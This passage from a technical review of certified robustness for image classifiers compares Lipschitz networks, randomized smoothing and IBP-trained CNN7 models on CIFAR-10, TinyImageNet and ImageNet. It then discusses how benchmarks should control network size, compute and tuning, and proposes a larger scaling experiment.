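| Channels | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
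| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Every doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. The gains from depth did level off. At 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 blocks did best. On all 1,000 classes, doubling from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255. These appear to be single runs, but chance is unlikely to produce four similar gains in a row.

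The same two sizes of LipNeXt, 64 million and 256 million parameters, also appear on the smaller datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2% → 73.2% | 45.9% → 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.3% → 44.1% | 21.8% → 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 32.0% → 35.0% | 15.2% → 18.0% |

At both radii, using a larger network helps more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and more still on TinyImageNet. At 108/255, the larger network does worse than the smaller one on CIFAR-10 but better on TinyImageNet. So for this family of networks, CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to how much a larger network can help on harder data.

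### How far to trust the large certificates

A certificate is valid only if the program's value for L is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way to estimate L, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. LiResNet uses this method. Brau and colleagues also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certifier and found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, the training method behind LiResNet. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more pictures than that figure allows.

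LipNeXt has a related weakness. It trains with 16-bit numbers and an approximate update, and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data. If each of 32 blocks stretched distances by 0.1% too much, the whole network would stretch them by 3.3% too much, and every certified radius would be 3.3% too large. This error would hardly affect the trends above, but it would invalidate some individual proofs.

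### SortNet and the ℓ∞ benchmarks

SortNet is the Lipschitz network most comparable to those in the CNN7 tables, because it uses the same datasets and ℓ∞ radii. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, designed it after proving why ordinary Lipschitz networks do badly under ℓ∞. To keep L at 1 in this norm, the absolute weights of each neuron must sum to at most 1. Suppose a neuron has to detect whether any of d binary inputs is 1. If all the inputs are 0 and one switches to 1, their average rises by only 1/d, while their maximum rises by 1. The maximum also keeps L at 1, because moving every input by at most ε moves the maximum by at most ε.

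They prove that on simple logical tasks of this kind, no network built from such weighted sums and one-input activations can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although a suitable function with L = 1 certifies ½. Scaling up such a network with more layers or neurons does not raise the 1/(2d) limit.

A SortNet neuron shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and sorted values of 3, 2 and 1, the output is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 = 2.125. Because sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, during training the program instead drops each input with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest, which gives the same result on average.

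The CIFAR-10 version has six fully connected layers, 5,120 neurons wide, and no convolutions. It has about 121 million parameters, seven times as many as CNN7. For the two larger datasets, the designers added a small ordinary network on top and certified that part with IBP.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet | Best ReLU network by 2022 | Best ReLU network by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.22% | 98.52% |
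| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.40% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 62.84% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.13% | 35.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 20.46% | 30.67% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 9.54% | 8.73% | about 14% |

SortNet achieves its five-point lead in certified accuracy at 8/255 with almost no loss of standard accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 54.84%, compared with 55.13% for CC-Dist, whose certified accuracy is 35.52%. The difference must come from SortNet's architecture or its size, but no experiment separates the two. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a larger SortNet, which took about four times as much computation to train, clearly improved on the smaller one on downscaled ImageNet, and they expected further growth to help.

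On TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, SortNet now trails the best ReLU networks partly because it is older. It matched or came close to the best ReLU networks of its time, but ReLU networks have since had four years of new losses and tuning. SortNet's disadvantage is clearer on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where SABR was already six points ahead in 2022.

### More data or a larger network

If a network classifies its training pictures robustly but fails on new ones, more data should help more than more parameters. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested this with pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment used no outside photographs. In each pass, 70% of the training pictures were generated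 and the rest were real.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, generated pictures raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78%, 1.39 points above its published result. A version without dropout, the random masking that normally limits overfitting, gained 5.28 points over its 36.50% on real pictures. On CIFAR-100, SortNet without dropout rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

The ℓ2 experiments varied both network size and data. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 after the longest training. GloRoNet is an early version of LiResNet.

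| Network | Real pictures only | With 5 million generated pictures | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, small | 63.81% | 68.00% | 4.19 points |
| LOT, large | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.66 points |
| GloRoNet, extra small | 64.14% | 66.34% | 2.20 points |
| GloRoNet, large | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 points |

Generated data helped more than larger networks did, and it also increased the gain from using a larger network. Moving from the smallest to the largest network added 0.58 points for LOT and 1.07 for GloRoNet with real images, and 1.05 and 1.78 respectively with generated images.

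LipNeXt shows the same interaction between network size and training data at a larger scale. On CIFAR-10 without generated data, enlarging the network raised standard accuracy but eventually reduced certified accuracy, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. With those images, doubling the network's size added another 0.9 points.

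LipNeXt with 512 million parameters also allows a rare comparison across norms. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255, just short of the benchmark's 2/255. LipNeXt therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at almost the benchmark radius, with a standard accuracy of 92.7%. CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy of 64.41% and a standard accuracy of 78.82%. LipNeXt had 30 times the parameters and millions of extra images, but it was not trained for ℓ∞, and its true ℓ∞ robustness may be higher than this lower bound. The conversion is useless at 8/255, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

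Real data may improve certified accuracy much more than generated data. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 1 million to 10 million generated pictures would add about 17 points, but in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments it changed the result by less than one. A likely reason is that all the generated pictures derive from the same 50,000 photographs.

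Not all the evidence suggests that data is the main limit. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, observed that Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. A later thesis, *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks*, however, reports that a theoretically more expressive activation barely improved accuracy, while the amount of training data was a key factor. Network size may explain the difference, since a small network can fail to fit images that a large one overfits. Altstidl and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy on real data predicts how much generated data will help.

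ImageNet already has 1.28 million training images, and Hu, Zou and colleagues didn't try adding generated data there because they expected little benefit. Lai and colleagues added two million generated images, which raised certified accuracy by 3.1 points for both LiResNet and BRONet. That gain is slightly larger than BRONet's 2.6-point lead over LiResNet without the generated images.

### Randomized smoothing

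Randomized smoothing avoids the question of architecture, because it certifies the majority vote of an ordinary classifier over noisy copies of a picture. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the leading class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the certified ℓ2 radius is

radius = σ/2 × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is a Lipschitz certificate too. Averaging over noise limits how fast z(p) can change to 1/σ, whatever the classifier inside, so the size of that classifier has no effect on the guarantee.

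Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this radius in 2019 and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They had to train their classifier to recognize noisy pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an off-the-shelf classifier. That raised the figure to 71% without further training. LipNeXt, which has two billion parameters, certifies 41.2% at a much smaller radius of 0.141.

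Later methods use more computation on each copy. *DensePure* (2022) cleans it several times with different random choices and takes a vote among the results. *DiffSmooth* (2023) cleans it once, then applies a second, local round of smoothing.

Smoothing requires more computation at test time and has a small chance of error. Hu, Zou and colleagues say it takes 100,000 runs of the classifier per picture to limit the chance of a false certificate to 0.1%. Certifying 1,000 pictures would then take as many runs as classifying the whole ImageNet validation set 2,000 times, so researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% or 2% of that set. With 1,000 pictures, a score of 71% has a sampling error of about ±2.8 points, which is too small to account for the lead over LipNeXt.

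Extra votes also do little to increase large radii. If all 100,000 votes agree, p₁ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. A million unanimous votes raise the limit only to 4.3σ.

Randomized smoothing is of little use for certifying the ℓ∞ radii in the CNN7 tables. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. On a full-size ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step when every pixel changes.

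### What carries over to IBP

The large Lipschitz networks show that networks can gain from size even when their robustness must be proved. IBP-trained networks might not, because the orthogonal layers that made this growth possible suit ℓ2 and not IBP. An orthogonal matrix turns a ball into another ball of the same size, so the ℓ2 bounds don't loosen at these layers, even over 32 blocks. IBP has to enclose the result in a box. Rotating a square by 45 degrees makes its enclosing box √2 times as wide, and a random rotation of n values widens it by a factor of about √(2n/π), or 18 for n = 512. LipNeXt's channel mixing would therefore loosen IBP's bounds, although its one-pixel shifts would not.

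SortNet is better evidence for the ℓ∞ benchmarks because it got past the plateau at 8/255 with a different kind of neuron. LiResNet is similarly encouraging because depth stopped being harmful when its designers changed the block. Shi and colleagues' residual networks still contain the kind of shortcut that IBP bounds loosely, so their results don't show whether a linear shortcut would work better with IBP.

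The results on size also weaken one argument for keeping CNN7, which is that enlarging it helps little. Mao and colleagues found that doubling its width added less than half a percentage point of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but they trained only on real images. LipNeXt and the networks of Altstidl and colleagues gained more from size when they were also trained on generated data.

Generated data is the easiest of these ideas to test on IBP-based methods, because the generated CIFAR-10 images are public and CNN7 could use them unchanged. A larger gap between training and test accuracy suggests a larger benefit. Plain IBP constrains the weights so strongly that it may overfit little, so MTL-IBP at 2/255, which constrains the network much less, would be the more promising candidate.

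## What a fair comparison should hold constant

LipNeXt and a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP differ in architecture, size, training data and training method, so their scores alone can't show which difference matters. Studies of certified training usually avoid this problem by running every method on CNN7. Training time and other factors can still vary, though, and the results cover only one size of network.

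### Three designs

| Design | What every method gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | One architecture of one size | Which method gets the most out of this network? |
| Same budget | A limit on compute or memory, to spend on any network | Which method should someone with these resources use? |
| Best network | A search over architectures and settings | How accurate a network can each method produce? |

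CTBENCH compares methods on the same network, but the methods need very different amounts of computation. Mao and colleagues measure the work per training step in units of T, the work in one ordinary step. IBP takes 2T, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion 4T, and SABR and MTL-IBP (M + 2)T, where M is the number of attack steps. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a training run on one GPU took about 3.3 hours with IBP, 6.7 with SABR, 10 with MTL-IBP and 31 with TAPS. In the time TAPS needs to train CNN7, IBP could train a network that takes nine times as long per pass.

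A limit on training time can considerably change how two architectures compare. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN7 led Wide ResNet by only 0.3 points in certified accuracy after 160 passes through the data, but CNN7 took 2.6 hours and Wide ResNet took 5.5. Wide ResNet completed only 70 passes in about 2.3 hours and reached a certified accuracy of 31.29%, so CNN7's lead was about three points when training times were roughly equal.

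A budget also has to specify whether it covers certification as well as training. In CTBENCH, certifying the IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 36 hours, eleven times as long as training it. The unit matters too, because a limit on operations would penalize wide networks more than a limit on GPU-hours would. Doubling CNN7's width requires 3.75 times as many multiply-adds, but in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments IBP training took only 1.7 times as long, presumably because the standard network is too small to fully use a modern GPU.

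The best-network design depends on how thoroughly researchers search. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 trials and measured the area its networks cover on a plot of standard against certified accuracy. A larger area means better trade-offs. The table shows how this area grew on TinyImageNet.

| Trials per method | SABR | MTL-IBP | MTL-IBP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0851 | 0.1032 | 21% |
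| 60 | 0.0914 | 0.1074 | 18% |
| 150 | 0.1030 | 0.1125 | 9% |
| 225 | 0.1102 | 0.1129 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.1124 | 0.1136 | 1% |

MTL-IBP and SABR have the same number of trials in every row, but a study that stopped at 60 trials would have shown a clear win for MTL-IBP because SABR took longer to tune.

The range of settings searched also matters. Kaulen and colleagues limited SABR's box to at most half the attack radius, although the best SABR network in CTBENCH at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 used 0.7 times the radius. Their SABR network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 used the maximum of 0.5 and scored 0.38 points below the CTBENCH network. The difference is within the variation between training runs, but a best setting at the edge of its range suggests that the search should have gone further.

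Fully verifying every trial would take too long, so the search used quick verifiers. For the networks that Kaulen and colleagues later verified fully, the rank correlation between quick and full results was 1.00 for IBP at 8/255 but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Each correlation is based on about a dozen networks, but the search may still have missed good MTL-IBP networks that only a strong verifier can certify.

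### The argument against a fixed network

The case against ranking methods on CNN7 alone rests on three premises:

1. The order of methods depends on the architecture.
2. Researchers chose CNN7 while IBP was the leading method, so it may suit IBP better than newer methods.
3. Users want the best network they can get, whatever its architecture.

If all three are true, a ranking on CNN7 may lead users to choose the wrong method.

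The evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the architecture is mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues found IBP 0.05 points ahead of SABR on the standard CNN7 and 0.97 points behind on a version twice as wide. But three runs in CTBENCH at this radius had standard deviations of 0.28 points for IBP and 0.62 for SABR. With single runs at each width, chance alone would often change the gap by a full point.

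A larger reversal occurs between IBP-R and SABR at 2/255. IBP-R is 4.3 points ahead on a small four-layer network and 2.0 points behind on CNN7. However, the IBP-R score for the small network comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training and verification may explain part of the reversal.

In other comparisons, the methods keep the same order. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 at half, standard and double width, and SABR beat IBP by 1.78, 1.75 and 1.44 points respectively. Shi and colleagues' improved version of IBP beat plain IBP and CROWN-IBP on CNN7, Wide ResNet and ResNeXt, on all three datasets and with every training schedule they tried. These three methods are closely related, so a new architecture is less likely to reorder them than, say, IBP and MTL-IBP. None of these comparisons on colour images uses a version of CNN7 more than twice the standard width. Small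 changes in architecture probably don't reorder the methods much, but nobody has tested large ones.

The history in the second premise is correct, but it doesn't follow that CNN7 favours IBP. Newer methods still use IBP bounds, so a network that suits IBP may suit them too. This objection is weaker at small radii, where newer methods give IBP little weight. Some of Kaulen and colleagues' best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 were trained with an IBP weight of only 0.001 or 0.002.

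Their comparison of five architectures is more direct evidence. Most of the best SABR networks used the standard CNN7, but only one of the best IBP networks did. If anything, the standard width suited SABR better than IBP, although the short time limit for verification may have contributed to this result.

A researcher who invents a new loss function needs a benchmark that shows whether the loss itself helps. If the new method also uses a larger network, a higher score could come from either change. Using the same network for every method isolates the effect of the loss, provided that all the methods are equally well tuned. The effect could still differ on another network.

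Compute is another reason to hold the network constant. Kaulen and colleagues used about 4,800 GPU-hours to search and verify four methods on CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 7,100 for TinyImageNet. Testing four more architectures on CIFAR-10 took almost 8,800 more. They warn that fair evaluation may already be limited to groups with large computing clusters. But a single IBP run on CNN7 takes about 20 minutes on one of their H100 GPUs, so a university group can at least test a new idea.

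A fixed network also limits how much researchers can improve their results by using more compute. Without one, a group with more GPUs can train a larger network and credit the improvement to its new loss. Even with a fixed network, the group can still train for longer or tune more extensively.

These are good reasons to keep CNN7 as the first test of a new method. But researchers need results on at least one much larger network, with the compute reported, before they recommend the method that does best on CNN7 for a network ten times as large.

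### An invented example

Suppose researchers use methods A and B to train networks of three sizes, measured by the computation needed per image. Training the same network takes four times as long with B as with A. All the numbers are invented.

| Network size | A, certified accuracy | A, GPU-hours | B, certified accuracy | B, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 10 | 58.0% | 40 |
| 4 | 61.0% | 40 | 60.5% | 160 |
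| 16 | 61.5% | 160 | 64.0% | 640 |

A leads on the smallest network and B on the one sixteen times as large. The three designs would give these results:

| Design | Networks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, size 1 | A at 1, B at 1 | A leads by 2.0 points |
| Same network, size 16 | A at 16, B at 16 | B leads by 2.5 points |
| Same budget, 40 GPU-hours | A at 4, B at 1 | A leads by 3.0 points |
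| Same budget, 160 GPU-hours | A at 16, B at 4 | A leads by 1.0 point |
| Best network up to size 16 | A at 16, B at 16 | B leads by 2.5 points |

All five results are correct. Someone limited to 160 GPU-hours should use A, even though B produces the best network. A benchmark would miss B's advantage if it tested only the smallest size, and would leave out the compute B needs if it reported only the best networks.

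Tuning widens the difference in compute. With 100 trials each at the largest size, A would need 16,000 GPU-hours and B 64,000. An equal number of trials would therefore give B four times as much compute, while an equal number of GPU-hours would give B only a quarter as many trials.

### When a small network is the goal

Some users need a small network, so poor performance at larger sizes doesn't matter to them. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for some aircraft computers, so Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of a prototype with 45 such networks. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores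 five possible pieces of advice.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and an output layer, for a total of 300 ReLU neurons and 13,305 parameters. CNN7 also has seven layers with weights, but on CIFAR-10 it has about 770 times as many ReLU neurons and 1,300 times as many parameters.

The proofs also differ in the range of inputs they cover. Image benchmarks test whether a network's answer stays the same within a tiny box around each test picture, while Katz and colleagues mostly checked rules over wide ranges of inputs. Under one rule, the network must not advise that the way is clear if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this rule covers every such situation within the stated ranges, including those in no test set.

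With only five inputs, a verifier can also cut the range of each input in half, check the resulting 32 smaller boxes separately, and repeat this wherever the bounds are still too loose. A single round on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. A training method that makes CNN7 easier to certify may therefore bring little benefit to a controller whose inputs a verifier can feasibly split. Kaulen and colleagues mention aircraft advisory systems as a safety-critical use of deep learning, but all their experiments use images.

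Image benchmarks are more relevant to small devices with cameras. MLPerf Tiny, a 2021 set of benchmarks for microcontrollers, includes CIFAR-10. Its reference network for that task takes up about 96 kilobytes, whereas CNN7 would need about 17 megabytes at one byte per parameter. Wong and Kolter's early networks, with about 200,000 parameters, would better represent the networks that run on such devices.

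Small networks are a legitimate target, but that doesn't justify choosing CNN7, which is far too large for many embedded systems and shallow compared with ordinary image classifiers. A benchmark for small devices should limit memory and response time and let each method use any network that fits.

### A feasible test of scale

Two recent studies already cover part of what a fair test needs. CTBENCH provides common code for the same-network design. The study by Kaulen and colleagues, which appeared at ICML in 2026, adds equal tuning budgets and compares five architectures, but only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and only up to twice the width of CNN7. A test of larger scale could have the following design:

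- The methods are IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP.
- The networks are versions of CNN7 at one, two and four times the standard width, each with seven and with 13 layers.
- The datasets are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, both at a radius of 2/255.
- Every combination gets 50 tuning trials, scored on held-out training images.
- The chosen settings get three training runs with different random seeds, scored on the test images.
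- The researchers publish the list of images that each network certifies, along with the memory and GPU-hours used for tuning, training and verification.

The widest seven-layer network needs about 15 times as many multiply-adds as CNN7, close to the range in the invented example. Plain IBP fitted the training data worse with thirteen layers than with seven, so the thirteen-layer test would show whether the newer methods have the same problem. If the radius is 2/255 on both datasets, it can't cause a difference between them, as it could with the customary 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

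SABR was still far behind after 60 trials, so 50 would be too few for a search from scratch. Each search should therefore start from the best settings that Kaulen and colleagues published for CNN7. This could favour methods whose settings carry over well to larger networks, so the researchers should also publish the best score after every ten trials. Readers could then see whether a method was still improving when its trials ran out.

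The 36 combinations of method, network and dataset require 1,800 tuning runs and 108 final runs, or 1,908 in total. The table gives the estimated compute in H100 GPU-hours, based on Kaulen and colleagues' timings.

| Step | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method on CNN7 | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| One run of each method on all six networks | 60 | 410 |
| All 50 tuning runs and three final runs | 3,200 | 21,600 |
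| Verification of the 54 final networks | 1,100 | 3,200 |

The second row uses an estimate that training all six networks takes 32 times as long as training CNN7. In the published timings for these methods on CIFAR-10, doubling the width multiplied training time by 1.74, and adding two layers multiplied it by 1.46. The estimate assumes that the next doubling of width increases training time in proportion to the multiply-adds, and that each further pair of layers adds as much time as the first.

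The last row assumes time limits per image of 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 250 seconds on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues found that these limits gave nearly the same sets of best networks as a limit of 1,000 seconds. They write that the shorter limit on CIFAR-10 cuts the time by more than a factor of ten, but their totals for MTL-IBP and SABR at 2/255 fall by factors of only six and seven. Verification could take considerably longer than the table's estimate, which does not account for the larger networks.

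The total is about 29,000 GPU-hours, or five months on eight H100s. That is large but realistic, since the timings Kaulen and colleagues published for their own experiments add up to almost 25,000 GPU-hours. It would be impractical on older hardware, because one pass of IBP training through CIFAR-10 took about seven seconds in their experiments but 55 seconds on the RTX 2080 Ti that Shi and colleagues used.

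A smaller group could start with CIFAR-10 alone, which would take about three weeks on eight H100s. It could also shrink the TinyImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pass would then take about twice as long as on CIFAR-10, because there are twice as many training images, and the 21,600 hours would fall to about 6,300. The two datasets would also have the same input size, so input size could not explain any difference between their results. But nobody could compare the scores with published TinyImageNet results.

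Much of the software needed for this comparison already exists. The standard search command in CTRAIN tunes a method for standard and certified accuracy together and returns the networks with the best trade-offs. According to its PyPI page, the library also includes the scripts and result files from the 2026 study. Researchers would mainly have to add the larger networks.

Paired comparisons require the published lists of images, and they would determine how small a change in the ranking the test could detect. Mao and colleagues' counts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 imply that two methods in CTBENCH disagree on about 15% of the test images on average. This is nearly twice the 8% assumed in the earlier examples, and it widens the paired interval from ±0.55 to ±0.76 points. To show that the ranking depends on network size, the test must detect a change in the gap between two methods from one network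 to another. If the errors on the two networks were independent, the interval for that change would be about ±1.1 points. Variation between training runs would widen it somewhat, even with three runs per network. The test would easily detect a reversal as large as the one between IBP-R and SABR, but it could miss a one-point change like the one between IBP and SABR at 8/255.
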